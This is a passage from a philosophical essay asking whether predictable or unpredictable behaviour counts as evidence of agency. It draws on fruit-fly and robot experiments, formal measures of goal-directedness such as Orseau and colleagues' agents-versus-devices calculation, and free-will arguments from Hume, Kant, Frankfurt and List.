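But natural selection can produce useful irregularity without the fly having any goal, just as it may have given the digger wasp her habit of checking the burrow. It would be better evidence of agency if a fly varied its behaviour more when being unpredictable helps it and less when precision does. Maye and colleagues think that brains do control this variation, and they cite an experiment in which inhibiting neurons in one part of the fly's brain made the timing of its walking more like ordinary noise.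 The experiment shows that the timing depends on a particular brain structure, but not that flies adjust it to suit their goals.

*Development under predation risk increases serotonin-signaling, variability of turning behavior and survival* comes closer. It compares 153 male fruit flies that grew up with spiders and 143 that did not. The measure was how far each fly's share of right turns in a maze was from the typical share for its group. The spread was 0.11 among flies reared with spiders and 0.08 among the others. But this is variation between flies, so a group in which half the flies always turn left and half always turn right would score very high, even though each fly is perfectly regular.

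### Hobart's demon

Many people who think that free choice requires a break in determinism hope that chance events in the brain could provide one. Hobart (1934), in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*, replies that such a break would make us less free. He argues that when someone blames herself by thinking "How selfish of me!", she takes her act to have come from a fault in her character. If nothing determined the act, it did not come from her selfishness or from anything else about her, so it gives her no reason to think badly of herself. Hobart compares it to a decision that "a freakish demon" put into her mind, or to her legs suddenly carrying her where she did not want to go.

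Hobart does not claim that determinism is true. He allows that the will may sometimes swerve a little by chance, but says that any such swerving is a loss of freedom.

Since the fly's initiator is largely deterministic, this argument does not apply to it directly. But Hobart's objection would still hold if the demon followed strict rules, because the decision still would not come from what the person is or cares about. Similarly, an unstable process can be fully determined and still be unrelated to what a fly needs at that moment. If a fly turns a second early because of a tiny difference in the voltage of one nerve cell, it has no more control over the timing than if it had turned by chance.

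Irregular behaviour can still be part of something an agent controls. A footballer who takes many penalties might glance at the stadium clock before each one and shoot left if the seconds are even and right if they are odd. She has a good reason to use this method, because it stops goalkeepers from learning her habits, but she has no such reason for shooting left on a particular occasion. Her choice of the method is evidence of agency, but a goalkeeper who saw only an irregular series of lefts and rights would not know whether she had chosen a method.

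### Letting chance supply the options

A popular answer to Hobart lets chance affect which options come to mind but not which of them a person takes. Bob Doyle, a writer on free will, traces the idea to William James in 1884. Ideas about what to do come up by chance, and the person's reasons, motives and feelings then cause her to act on one of them. Dennett, himself a compatibilist, proposed a version in 1978. Information Philosopher's *What if Libertarians Had Accepted What Dan Dennett Gave Them in 1978?* recounts that he thought it would appeal to libertarians, the incompatibilists who believe that people have free choice. His model has a "consideration-generator" whose output is partly undetermined, and the person then reasons about that output.

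The person's control in this process comes from selection. Suppose a woman would rank ten restaurants from best to worst if she thought of them all, but only three come to mind, at random. She goes to the best of the three. She will eat in different places on different evenings, always with a reason for preferring the one she picks to the other two. Her chance of ending up at one of her top five is 11 in 12, compared with 1 in 2 if she picked one of the three at random.

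Variation also helps her discover better restaurants, which she could never do if the same three came to mind every evening. But the variation doesn't have to be undetermined, since a seeded random-number generator could suggest restaurants just as well. Dennett's model is a variation on "generate and test", the computer scientist Herbert Simon's method of problem solving by machine, according to Information Philosopher's *Objections to Two-Stage Models*. If she could think of all ten restaurants every time, and her tastes stayed the same, she would always go to her favourite. She would have more control than before, and her behaviour would be perfectly regular.

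This may be why most libertarians ignored Dennett's offer. Once three restaurants have come to mind, the woman's preferences settle where she goes, and she could have gone elsewhere only if she had happened to think of something else. Anyone who wants her to be able to go either way after weighing the options will find that inadequate. The philosopher Robert Kane wants indeterminism in the decision itself. Information Philosopher's *Libet’s Experiments and the Two-Stage Model* calls him a dramatic exception and objects that chance at that point would make decisions random. A libertarian can answer that someone torn between two things she wants will act on a desire of her own whichever way the decision goes. That is a fair reply to the demon, but nothing about her explains why she acted on one desire and not the other.

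Brains may not keep the two parts of the process separate. Rolls (2012), in *Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making*, shows that in decision-making networks of neurons, random firing before the options appear can influence which one is chosen. That does little harm if the options are about equally good, but if it often made a person take the worse of two options, it would be a weakness in her control.

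The flies in the blank drum showed variation but had no opportunity for selection, because nothing they did had any effect. So the design gives good evidence of spontaneity but removes the evidence we would need to credit the flies with a goal. Maye and colleagues suggest that spontaneous turns let a fly find out which of the changes it sees result from its own behaviour. Testing this would require giving the fly control of the drum and observing how it used what it learned.

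### Robots that cheat

People who deal with a machine usually can't see whether anything inside it selects among options, so they have to judge by its behaviour. Several experiments have studied how people interpret a robot that does something unexpected.

In 2010 Elaine Short, Justin Hart and two colleagues had people at Yale play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot. Hart describes the three conditions in a set of lecture slides, *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*. For some players the robot was always fair. For others it announced on three rounds that it had won when it had lost or tied. For the rest it did the same on three rounds but also changed its hand to the winning sign. People found the fair robot boring and took the false announcements for a malfunction. When the robot changed its hand, they thought it was cheating, engaged with it more and attributed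 more agency to it.

Both kinds of cheating broke the pattern equally often, so irregularity alone cannot explain the difference. Changing the hand looks like something a player would do to win. A 2015 follow-up by Alex Litoiu and others supports this explanation. Their robot cheated to win, lose or tie, and people were more likely to regard it as an agent when it cheated to win.

Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, tested whether any breach of good manners would have the same effect. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, played 30 rounds each. Twice in the middle ten rounds, when the robot lost, it cheated, swore or insulted the player, depending on the group. In the control group, it said that it needed to stretch its hand. Players in the cheating group spoke on average 35% of all their words during those two rounds, compared with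 15% for insults, 10% for swearing and 7% for stretching. In written descriptions afterwards, only the cheating group credited the robot with significantly more agency than the control group did. But the cheating group did not differ significantly from the swearing or insult groups, so it is too early to say that cheating makes a robot seem more of an agent than other rudeness does.

A higher rating also may not mean that people have detected a mind. Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, showed 179 people videos of either a man or a robot playing Battleship. The player was honest in one video and moved a ship to avoid a hit in the other. On a seven-point scale of intentionality, the robot's average rose from 4.91 to 5.29 when it cheated, and the man's rose from 5.02 to 5.81. The viewers already knew that the man had intentions, so they were probably judging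 how deliberate the particular act looked, and they may have done the same with the robot.

### Minds in unpredictable gadgets

Cheating has an obvious motive, so it cannot show the effect of unpredictability alone. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) report six studies of that effect in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*. In one, 32 people read about 30 gadgets, including an alarm clock called Clocky. Some read a predictable description, in which the owner could program Clocky to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. Others read an unpredictable description, in which Clocky would do one or the other. Participants rated how far the gadgets had minds, intentions, emotions and similar traits on a seven-point scale. The average was 2.02 for the unpredictable gadgets and 1.69 for the predictable ones. The unpredictable descriptions also took control away from the owner,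 so either factor could have caused the difference.

In another study, 55 museum visitors each typed ten yes-or-no questions to what they thought was the operating system of the robot Asimo. The answers came in random order and had nothing to do with the questions. Some visitors got five yeses and five noes, while others got eight of one and two of the other. On a five-point scale of mental qualities, the average rating was 1.87 for the even mixture, 1.57 for mostly yes and 1.26 for mostly no. The even mixture scored significantly higher than the other two conditions combined, though its lead over mostly yes could easily be chance. Since all the answers were equally mindless, the higher ratings for the even mixture were a mistake. The mistake was small, because most visitors gave ratings close to 1, which meant "not at all".

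When the researchers asked 39 people whether predictable or unpredictable movement was more typical of a human, 24 chose predictable movement. Waytz and colleagues think that people look for a mind when they want to understand and predict something and cannot easily do so. To test this, they showed 63 people the same videos of a robot and offered some of them a dollar for each correct prediction of what it would do next. Those people rated the robot's mental qualities at an average of 2.20 out of 7, and the rest rated them at 1.65. Since both groups saw the same behaviour, only the viewers' situation can explain the difference. In the last study, people who had been told to describe a dog, a robot, a clock or some moving shapes in human terms felt better able to understand and predict them.

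An observer who finds a machine unpredictable may therefore credit it with a mind because doing so might make it predictable. This is sensible, since talk of beliefs and goals often helps us predict people. But the success of this approach should count as evidence of a mind only if the predictions come true, and Asimo's visitors could never have predicted its answers by working out what it believed.

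Irregularity that looks human is easy to build into a machine. In a 2022 experiment in Genoa, the humanoid robot iCub pressed buttons in a shared task, controlled either by a person in another room or by a program. The first author, Francesca Ciardo, told IO+ in *Response time variability in robots can be perceived as human-like* that her team had programmed the robot by slightly varying the average human response profile. Inverse reports that when the program was in control, people judged correctly 50% of the time, the same as guessing, and that when a person was in control, they did so more than 50% of the time. The researchers concluded that the program had passed a nonverbal version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human. These figures imply that people still answered "human" more often when a human was in control, so the pass was not perfect, but varying the delays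 was enough to make many people think that a person was pressing the buttons.

### Whose cheating it was

The rock-paper-scissors robots also had hidden operators. One of Short's co-authors controlled Nico during the games, and an operator outside the room controlled the robot in the 2020 experiment. One player complained afterwards of the robot's "callousness" in rigging the game. The researchers had planned when the robot would cheat and the operator carried out the plan, so the robot had no part in the decision.

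So a player could see behaviour that was unexpected, aimed at winning and even annoying, and still be wrong about whose it was. A slot machine is a similar case without the deception. The player cannot predict the next result, and the operator may not be able to either, but the manufacturer chose the odds. Designers can leave each outcome to chance and still be responsible for the range of outcomes and how often each occurs.

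## The thermostat, and a calculation that separates agents from devices

If neither regular nor irregular behaviour settles whether something is an agent, the evidence has to come from another feature of its behaviour. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), suggested looking at how it responds to an obstacle. Iron filings fly to a magnet, and Romeo goes to Juliet in just as straight a line if nothing is between them. But if someone covers the poles of the magnet with a card, the filings stay pressed against the card for ever, whereas if someone builds a wall between the lovers, Romeo soon climbs it or finds a way round. Romeo can change his path indefinitely to reach a fixed end, while the filings follow a fixed path that gets them to the magnet only if nothing happens to block it.

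James makes the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog at the bottom of a pail of water. Both head straight for the surface. If an inverted jar of water is above them, the bubbles rise into it and stay there, while the frog explores, swims back down and comes up outside the rim. James concludes that pursuing future ends and choosing the means to them are the "mark and criterion" of a mind.

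His test is for flexibility, so Romeo could climb the same wall at the same spot every night for a year and still pass, as long as he would use the gate if someone put spikes on the wall.

It is less clear that everything that passes the test has a mind. James describes a frog after physiologists had removed its head. If they put acid on its right knee, it wiped the acid off with its right foot. If they then cut off that foot, it would often use the left one. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes argued that a mere trigger could only have moved the stump, so the frog must have been trying to get rid of the acid. But a spinal cord could contain a second reflex that starts when the first fails to stop the irritation. James declined to judge whether their conclusion followed. The frog's behaviour is fair evidence of a goal, but much weaker evidence that the frog considered which foot to use.

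### Feedback and the intentional stance

Half a century later, engineers were building machines that pursued a fixed end by varying the means. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study any object, living or not, through its outputs and how they depend on its inputs. They thought that only some machines have purposes in this sense. A clockmaker has a purpose in making a clock, but the clock itself moves in an orderly way without working towards any final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target does work towards one. Both machines are designed and behave regularly, so neither design nor regularity can explain why only the torpedo is purposeful.

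The torpedo relies on negative feedback. It measures the gap between its course and the target, steers to reduce the gap, and measures again. If the ship turns, the gap changes and so does the steering. The sociologist of science Andrew Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as feedback.

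A thermostat is a household example. When it is set to 20 degrees, it turns the heating on below 20 and off above 20. If a window is open, the heating runs for longer and the room still stays near 20. The thermostat has a constant end and uses a single means more or less, which can look like varying the means. If the boiler fails, it has no other way to heat the room.

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whether we should say that the thermostat has a goal depends on how we can best predict it. We can predict a thing from its physical make-up and the laws of physics (the physical stance), from what its makers designed it to do (the design stance), or by treating it as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires (the *intentional stance*). On Dennett's view, we are justified in crediting a thing with beliefs and desires to the extent that this helps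 us predict it.

This makes predictability a condition of agency, whereas the argument from regularity says that predictability rules out agency. If a chess player's moves had nothing to do with winning, assuming that she wanted to win would not help us predict them, and the intentional stance would give us no reason to call her an agent.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare three cases to show when the intentional stance helps. We could say that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws give us directly. AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the Go-playing program that proposes moves, reacts to each position by a fixed rule and can play well without looking ahead. But that rule is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is a short description.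 The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. Dennett called it the simplest artefact that can sustain the stance.

### Devices, agents and Bayes' rule

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation, which starts from a record of what a system observed and did. They call a system a *device* when we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when we describe it by the goal it pursues. We can describe anything in either way, so they calculate which description makes the record less surprising.

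They tried it on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons.

The calculation first measures how well the triangle's moves fit a device. A device in this grid reacts to what is in the cell ahead of it (a wall, empty space or one of the four balloons) and to its own last move. That makes 24 situations, and choosing one of four moves for each gives about 280 trillion possible rules. The calculation combines all of these, along with versions that sometimes depart from their rule, into a single prediction called a mixture. The first time a situation comes up, the mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle then makes the same move whenever that situation recurs, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. Six identical moves in one situation therefore get a probability of 1 in 84, compared with 1 in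 4,096 if each move were guessed at random. Multiplying the probabilities of all the moves in the record gives M_d, the probability of the behaviour if the triangle is a device.

The second step does the same for agents. It gives equal weight to each of the four balloons as the possible goal. For each balloon, the calculation finds the best moves from every cell. An agent might make a best move most of the time, some of the time or hardly ever, so the calculation averages over all these error rates. Suppose the triangle makes 19 moves and each is the only best move towards the red balloon. If red is the goal, the record has a probability of 1 in 20. Since red has a weight of one quarter, the record's probability under the whole mixture is at least 1 in 80. Under blind guessing, it would be 1 in 275 billion. The probability of the record under this second mixture is M_g.

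In the third step, each mixture gets a prior probability of one half. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the triangle is an agent, and the two halves cancel out:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Because M_d and M_g are tiny, the researchers report negative log likelihoods, which are the probabilities' natural logarithms with the sign reversed. A lower score means a better prediction. A score of 18.01, for example, corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 66 million. If one description scores d lower than the other, the odds in its favour are e^d to 1, where e is about 2.718.

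| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, by more than 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have done | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

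A triangle that always circles and a triangle that always takes the shortest route to the magenta balloon both move regularly, but the calculation classifies the first as a device and the second as an agent. Their device scores are almost the same. Their agent scores differ because we would expect something that wanted a balloon to go straight to it rather than circle. Regularity doesn't count against agency in either case.

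Irregularity did not count as evidence of agency either. The random triangle has a probability of only 0.08 of being an agent. The 0.92 for "device" means only that the device mixture predicted its moves less badly than the agent mixture, since Orseau and colleagues allow no third possibility. Guessing each of its 100 moves by rolling a four-sided die would score 138.63, which is better than either mixture. If we added "it moves at random" as a third description and gave all three the same prior, the random description would be about 95% probable.

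The third row of the table shows that something can be an agent without being a good one. The triangle took nearly twice as long as it had to, yet the odds in favour of agency are higher than for the direct route, because a long journey through a maze to a hard-to-reach balloon provides more evidence.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops a related measure that gives random behaviour a score of zero. In its example, a mouse has cheese to its left or its right, equally often. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, it scores 0.69. If it does so 80% of the time, it scores 0.19. We can add a mouse that always goes right, wherever the cheese is. It is at least as regular as the first mouse, but it scores zero because assuming that it wants cheese predicts its behaviour no better than guessing. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores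 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its behaviour just as well. The paper notes that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

These numbers concern goal-directed agency, the lowest grade. The calculation doesn't test whether the triangle weighed one balloon against another. The triangle chose nothing, because the experimenter decided its moves. The goal behind the path to the magenta balloon was the experimenter's, just as the cheating robot's trick was its researchers'. A record of behaviour can be good evidence that something is pursuing a goal without showing whether it is the thing observed or whoever controls it.

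The method is also hard to extend beyond a toy grid. Orseau and colleagues suggest including every rule that a computer could follow and giving longer rules less weight. But some of these rules consist of a general planning program and a goal. Any agent is therefore also a device, with a description longer by at most the length of the planning program, so the odds in favour of agency can never rise above a fixed ceiling. The researchers consider also penalising rules for computing time, which would count against devices that plan. Agents would not be penalised for planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, the researchers propose penalising agents more heavily for complicated goals. These adjustments are reasonable, but someone has to choose them.

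### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this kind of calculation uses only what a system actually does. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, but we can predict its behaviour perfectly by describing it as minimising the flow of water. They also point out that in very simple cases, such as a single choice between two options, the behaviour is already so easy to describe that mentioning a goal cannot make it easier.

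They propose a causal test, under which an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The rock would not grow if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets its price to make a profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse standing between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten. The floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse ends up in the square it didn't choose. It gets the cheese 70% of the time if it sets off to the right and 30% if it sets off to the left. Suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse now ends up in the square it didn't choose three times in four. Setting off to the left now gets it the cheese 70% of the time. Given enough attempts to learn this, a mouse that wants the cheese will switch to the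 left, while a mouse with a habit of going right will not. A second experiment can show what the mouse cares about for its own sake. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, a mouse that only wants cheese will stop responding to changes in the ice.

This is a more exact version of the test that Fabre gave his wasp when he emptied her burrow and watched her seal it anyway. Unlike James's test, it doesn't require the experimenter to put anything in the way. Agents that behave predictably can pass it easily. In fact, to prove that their method identifies agents correctly, Kenton and colleagues assume that agents always adopt the best available rule and break ties in a fixed order. An agent that switched between equally good rules for no reason would make the experiment harder to interpret.

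The thermostat fails. Suppose an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools the room. At 19 degrees the thermostat switches the heater on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves the heater on. The thermostat is still measuring the temperature, so it receives evidence of the change, but it can respond only by keeping the heater on. Its failure therefore differs from that of a person who leaves the heater on because they don't know about the rewiring.

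Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on this definition and exclude the thermostat for much the same reason. Whatever the thermostat "knows" about heaters and rooms exists only in its design.

The answer changes if we include the people who designed the thermostat. If they had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat to turn it on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Likewise, they say that for most programs that learn by trial and error, the training process is an agent but the finished program generally isn't, because it has stopped learning. They think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

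This seems to support the view that a machine's behaviour is really its designer's, but only for some changes. When a window is open, the thermostat adjusts the heating without any help. An engineer could also easily add a part that reverses the switch whenever the temperature has been moving the wrong way for ten minutes. The improved thermostat would cope with the electrician's rewiring by itself and would count as an agent, at least with respect to that change, though it would be almost as simple as before and just as much a product of design. So a designed machine can pass the causal test without anything like thought.

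### Whether agency depends on the frame

The thermostat has so far been classed as a borderline case, a non-agent and part of an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this variation is unavoidable. They divide the 2009 definition of agency by Barandiaran and others into four conditions, which concern an agent's boundary, the source of its actions, its goal and its ability to adapt. They claim that checking each condition requires commitments that the system itself does not settle, and they call a set of such commitments a reference frame.

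The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can shift. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in our model, and Kenton and colleagues accept that this is true of their own test. Goals are too easy to attribute. A broken thermostat stuck at a setting of 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the temperature to 20, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

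The fourth condition is the most relevant to regularity. A rule that assigns one action to each input can be called adaptive, since its output changes with its input, or fixed, since it always gives the same output for the same input. Both descriptions imply the same behaviour for every input, so someone who says "it always does the same thing" and someone who replies "it responds to its circumstances" can both be right about the same thermostat.

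One of Orseau and colleagues' examples shows that such a choice can reverse the result for the same path. The triangle heads for one balloon, then turns away and goes to another. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, the agent score is 92.14 and the device score is 64.49, so the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. If agents can occasionally change their goals, the agent score falls to 30.30, and the odds are about 700 trillion to one that the triangle is an agent.

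Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score such as the one MacDermott and colleagues propose measures how well a system fits a model that we brought to it. One of their reasons is that we can always describe a goal more or less finely. A mouse that runs to the cheese in a grid may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger, and it may or may not still go for the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. Its behaviour fits all of these goals equally well.

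Experiments can answer some of these doubts. To find out whether the mouse is after cheese in particular, we can offer it bread. No finite number of trials will rule out every alternative, but that is true of measurement in general and doesn't show that the mouse has no goal. The other problems they raise are harder. They argue that when two mice compete for the same cheese, the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out, because what each mouse should do depends on what the other will do. They accept that the measures can still be useful if people state the assumptions behind them.

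Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. They also propose looking for agency in how a system processes information rather than in how it behaves. The best poker player may lose because of bad cards, and two systems can behave alike while working differently inside, as a player and a look-up table of her moves would. They distinguish three classes of system. The simplest react to the present input and remember nothing. Others have a memory but always use it in the same way. In the third class, a system's own activity changes the rules by which it responds. They argue that only systems in this class could be agents, though not all of them need be.

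Looking inside a machine is sensible, and it would have revealed the hidden operators of the rock-paper-scissors robots, but we still have to choose how to describe the machine. Kagan and colleagues list the on/off thermostat among systems without memory and the "bang-bang" thermostat among those with memory, although a bang-bang thermostat also just switches the heating on and off. One reason to classify them differently might be that many thermostats start heating at 19 degrees and stop at 21, so at 20 they keep doing whatever they were doing before, which is a kind of memory. Whether this difference matters depends on how closely we look at the thermostat.

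A machine's goals can also be hard to find by looking inside it. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that many different sets of numbers can serve the same goal, but acknowledge that their program may not have been good enough at reading the numbers.

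In 2004 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders proposed that, before asking whether something is an agent, we should state the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features we are observing. We can then ask whether, at that level, it interacts with its surroundings, changes its state without an outside cause and adapts its own rules. Someone who sees only a machine's moves over many games may find that it adapts, while someone who can also read its program may see one unchanging rule for learning.

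This suggests that agency can depend on the frame without being merely a matter of opinion. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 120 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Neither speed is the real one, but it would be wrong to say that she is moving at 50 relative to the track. Similarly, the thermostat by itself does not adapt to a heater that cools, but the thermostat together with its designers does. We can check both statements. For example, an electrician can show that the thermostat by itself would not adapt.

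The comparison is imperfect because physics has an exact rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, and there is no such rule for agency. Abel and colleagues do not yet have a mathematical definition of a frame or a proof of their claim. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is too strong if the aim is to predict what something will do. For the triangle that changed balloons, one way of describing it as an agent scored 92.14 and the other 30.30 on the same path, so the record favours the frame in which agents can change their minds. The advantage of this more permissive frame was not automatic, because it has to spread its predictions over many possible changes of goal and loses a little accuracy whenever the goal stays the same.

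However, people want more from a description than prediction. A tenant who wonders whether the flat will be warm tonight can treat the thermostat as wanting the room at 20 degrees and will usually be right, but an electrician who has just rewired the heater needs a description of the mechanism.

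## The person whose choices can be predicted

People constantly predict what others will do, mostly by considering what they want and believe. When a prediction comes true, hardly anyone concludes that the other person made no choice. David Hume relied on this in section VIII of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He describes a prisoner with no money or influence, who is as sure that the gaoler will not let him out as he is that the walls will hold. If the prisoner tries to escape, he works on the stone and iron because he thinks they are more likely to give way than the gaoler. On his way to the scaffold, he is as sure that his guards will stay loyal as he is that the axe will kill him.

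Hume concludes that people's motives and characters lead to actions as regularly as physical causes lead to effects. He doesn't think this takes away anyone's freedom, which he defines as the power to act or not act as one wills. The gaoler has that power, since he would unlock the door if he decided to, while a prisoner in chains lacks it. When someone's behaviour looks irregular, Hume thinks we have left out a relevant circumstance. A kind man who gives a rude answer, for example, may have toothache or have missed his dinner.

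The prisoner is as sure that the gaoler will keep him in as he is that the wall will. But if a royal pardon arrived, the gaoler would read it and open the door, while the wall would be unaffected. The gaoler consistently refuses to let him out because he has a reason to refuse, and he would stop refusing if that reason went away.

Immanuel Kant agreed that conduct might be predictable, but he wanted a stronger kind of freedom. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he wrote that if we knew all of a person's motives and outward circumstances, we could calculate what he would do as certainly as an eclipse, and still maintain that he was free. But he scorned the idea that an action is free as long as its causes lie inside the person. He called this the "freedom of a turnspit", after the clockwork device that turns roasting meat by itself once someone has wound it up. He reasoned that nobody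 can change the past, so if what I do today follows from the past, it isn't in my power today, whether or not the causes ran through my mind.

Kant's solution was that a person has two aspects. Her actions, as we observe them in time, follow from earlier causes, but as she is in herself, she is outside time and responsible for the whole character we observe. It is hard to understand how something outside time could choose anything, and most later compatibilists have done without this idea. They can still answer the gibe about the turnspit, because a turnspit, unlike a person, has no reasons for what it does and so keeps turning when the meat is burnt.

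Martin Luther is the usual example of a person who presents his own choice as predictable. In 1521 he refused to take back his criticism of the Catholic Church and allegedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Daniel Dennett pointed out in 1984 that Luther was taking full responsibility, not making an excuse, and that we regard his refusal as a free choice even if he really could not have done anything else. List instead takes the remark to mean that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

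The gaoler, Kant's calculable man and Luther are predictable because they act on stable reasons. Someone with firm reasons for an action will probably repeat it if their circumstances stay the same. We would expect this kind of regularity from an agent, so it can hardly be evidence against agency.

### The device that was never used

Dennett's reading of Luther needs some support, since people often say "I can't" when they mean "I won't". Harry Frankfurt's 1969 paper *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* provides it with cases where someone really has no alternative, but whatever rules out the alternatives plays no part in what he does.

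Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, retells a later version by Peter van Inwagen. Gunnar plans to shoot Ridley. Cosser, a neurosurgeon who also wants Ridley out of the way, secretly puts a device in Gunnar's brain. If Gunnar's resolve weakens, Cosser will switch the device on, giving Gunnar an irresistible desire to shoot. But Gunnar's resolve never weakens. He shoots Ridley for his own reasons, and Cosser never switches the device on.

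Gunnar seems just as responsible as he would have been without the device, yet he was going to shoot Ridley either way. Frankfurt concluded that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. The case also counts against step 3 of the argument from regularity, the claim that whatever chooses could do something else in the same circumstances, because Gunnar apparently chose to shoot when he could not have avoided it.

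Steward accepts that Gunnar could not have avoided shooting Ridley but thinks he could have avoided *acting*. A man who drops a gun that goes off may shoot someone without performing any action. Similarly, if Cosser had used the device to make sure the shooting happened, it would have been Cosser's action and not Gunnar's. So Gunnar had an alternative, which was to do nothing and leave the shooting to Cosser. This rescues step 3 only if a man who shoots because of an implanted desire is not acting, and a defender of Frankfurt can reply that he is, since he still aims and fires because he wants to.

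### List's three conditions

List accepts that free will requires alternatives but denies that determinism removes them. He holds that his three conditions for free will mentioned earlier are necessary and together sufficient.

The first is intentional agency, or acting on beliefs and desires. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List gives the example of asking one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and another, the next day, to King's Cross. A physical description of the two brains and the two cars would hardly reveal what the journeys had in common. We can explain both journeys if we assume that each driver understood the request and had a reason to carry it out. Dennett would say that anything we can successfully explain and predict in this way is an agent. List allows for a more cautious view, in which this success is evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence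 that someone can drive.

The second condition is having alternatives, and the third is causal control, meaning that the agent's mental states make the difference to what it does. When List raises his arm to vote in a committee, his intention to vote makes the difference because his arm would have stayed down without it, and would still have gone up with it if the circumstances had been slightly different. But his arm could have gone up without the exact state his neurons were in, because he could have had the same intention and acted on it if a few neurons had fired differently.

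An agent's choices can be predictable. List dislikes alcoholic drinks and orders a non-alcoholic one whenever he goes to a restaurant. His friends know this and can predict his order, but he maintains that the choice is still his and that he could choose otherwise.

Critics of compatibilism usually attack its account of "could". In Hume's conditional version, someone could have done otherwise if she would have done so had she chosen to. List (2014), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, finds this too weak. Suppose a man has an obsession so deep that he can never try to do anything else. It may still be true that he would succeed if he tried, but we would not say that he could do otherwise. Some recent compatibilists appeal to general abilities instead. List objects that a pianist may have the general ability to play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly and yet be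 unable to play it at an audition because she freezes. He therefore wants "could" to mean that the other action was possible, with no "if" attached.

### Open options in a determined brain

This looks like what determinism rules out. List answers by distinguishing between levels of description, as in the earlier example of the toy number generator. The distinction applies in the same way to a person.

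Suppose a woman's brain and surroundings can be in either of two exact states, a1 and a2. A psychologist would give both the same description, A: she wants a hot drink, likes tea and coffee about equally, and has both in the cupboard. The laws of nature take a1 to an exact state in which she makes tea, which the psychologist describes as B, and a2 to one in which she makes coffee, which the psychologist describes as C.

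| Level | State before | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Exact states | a1 | Tea only |
| Exact states | a2 | Coffee only |
| Psychological description | A | Tea (B) or coffee (C) |

List defines an event as possible at a given time if it happens in some history that the laws allow and that matches the actual history up to then. Suppose the woman was in a1 and made tea. At the level of exact states, only the actual history matches, so coffee was impossible. At the psychological level, A followed by C (coffee) matches as well as A followed by B (tea), so coffee was possible for her. The definition and the laws are the same in both cases.

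The example shows only that the two levels can differ. List has a separate argument that the psychological level is the right one for questions about what people can do. The best explanations of human behaviour, from everyday psychology to economics, treat people as choosing among several options. Economists sometimes predict different choices when an option is added, even if nobody takes that option. List thinks we should believe in whatever our best explanations require, as long as it is consistent with the rest of science. Unemployment doesn't appear in quantum mechanics, he says, but nobody concludes that it is unreal.

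List accepts that new discoveries could overturn this. If psychology turned out to be deterministic, so that a full description of someone's beliefs, desires and situation left only one action possible, he would agree that the person lacked free will. He thinks this is unlikely, because factors such as genes and upbringing explain only part of the differences in how people behave.

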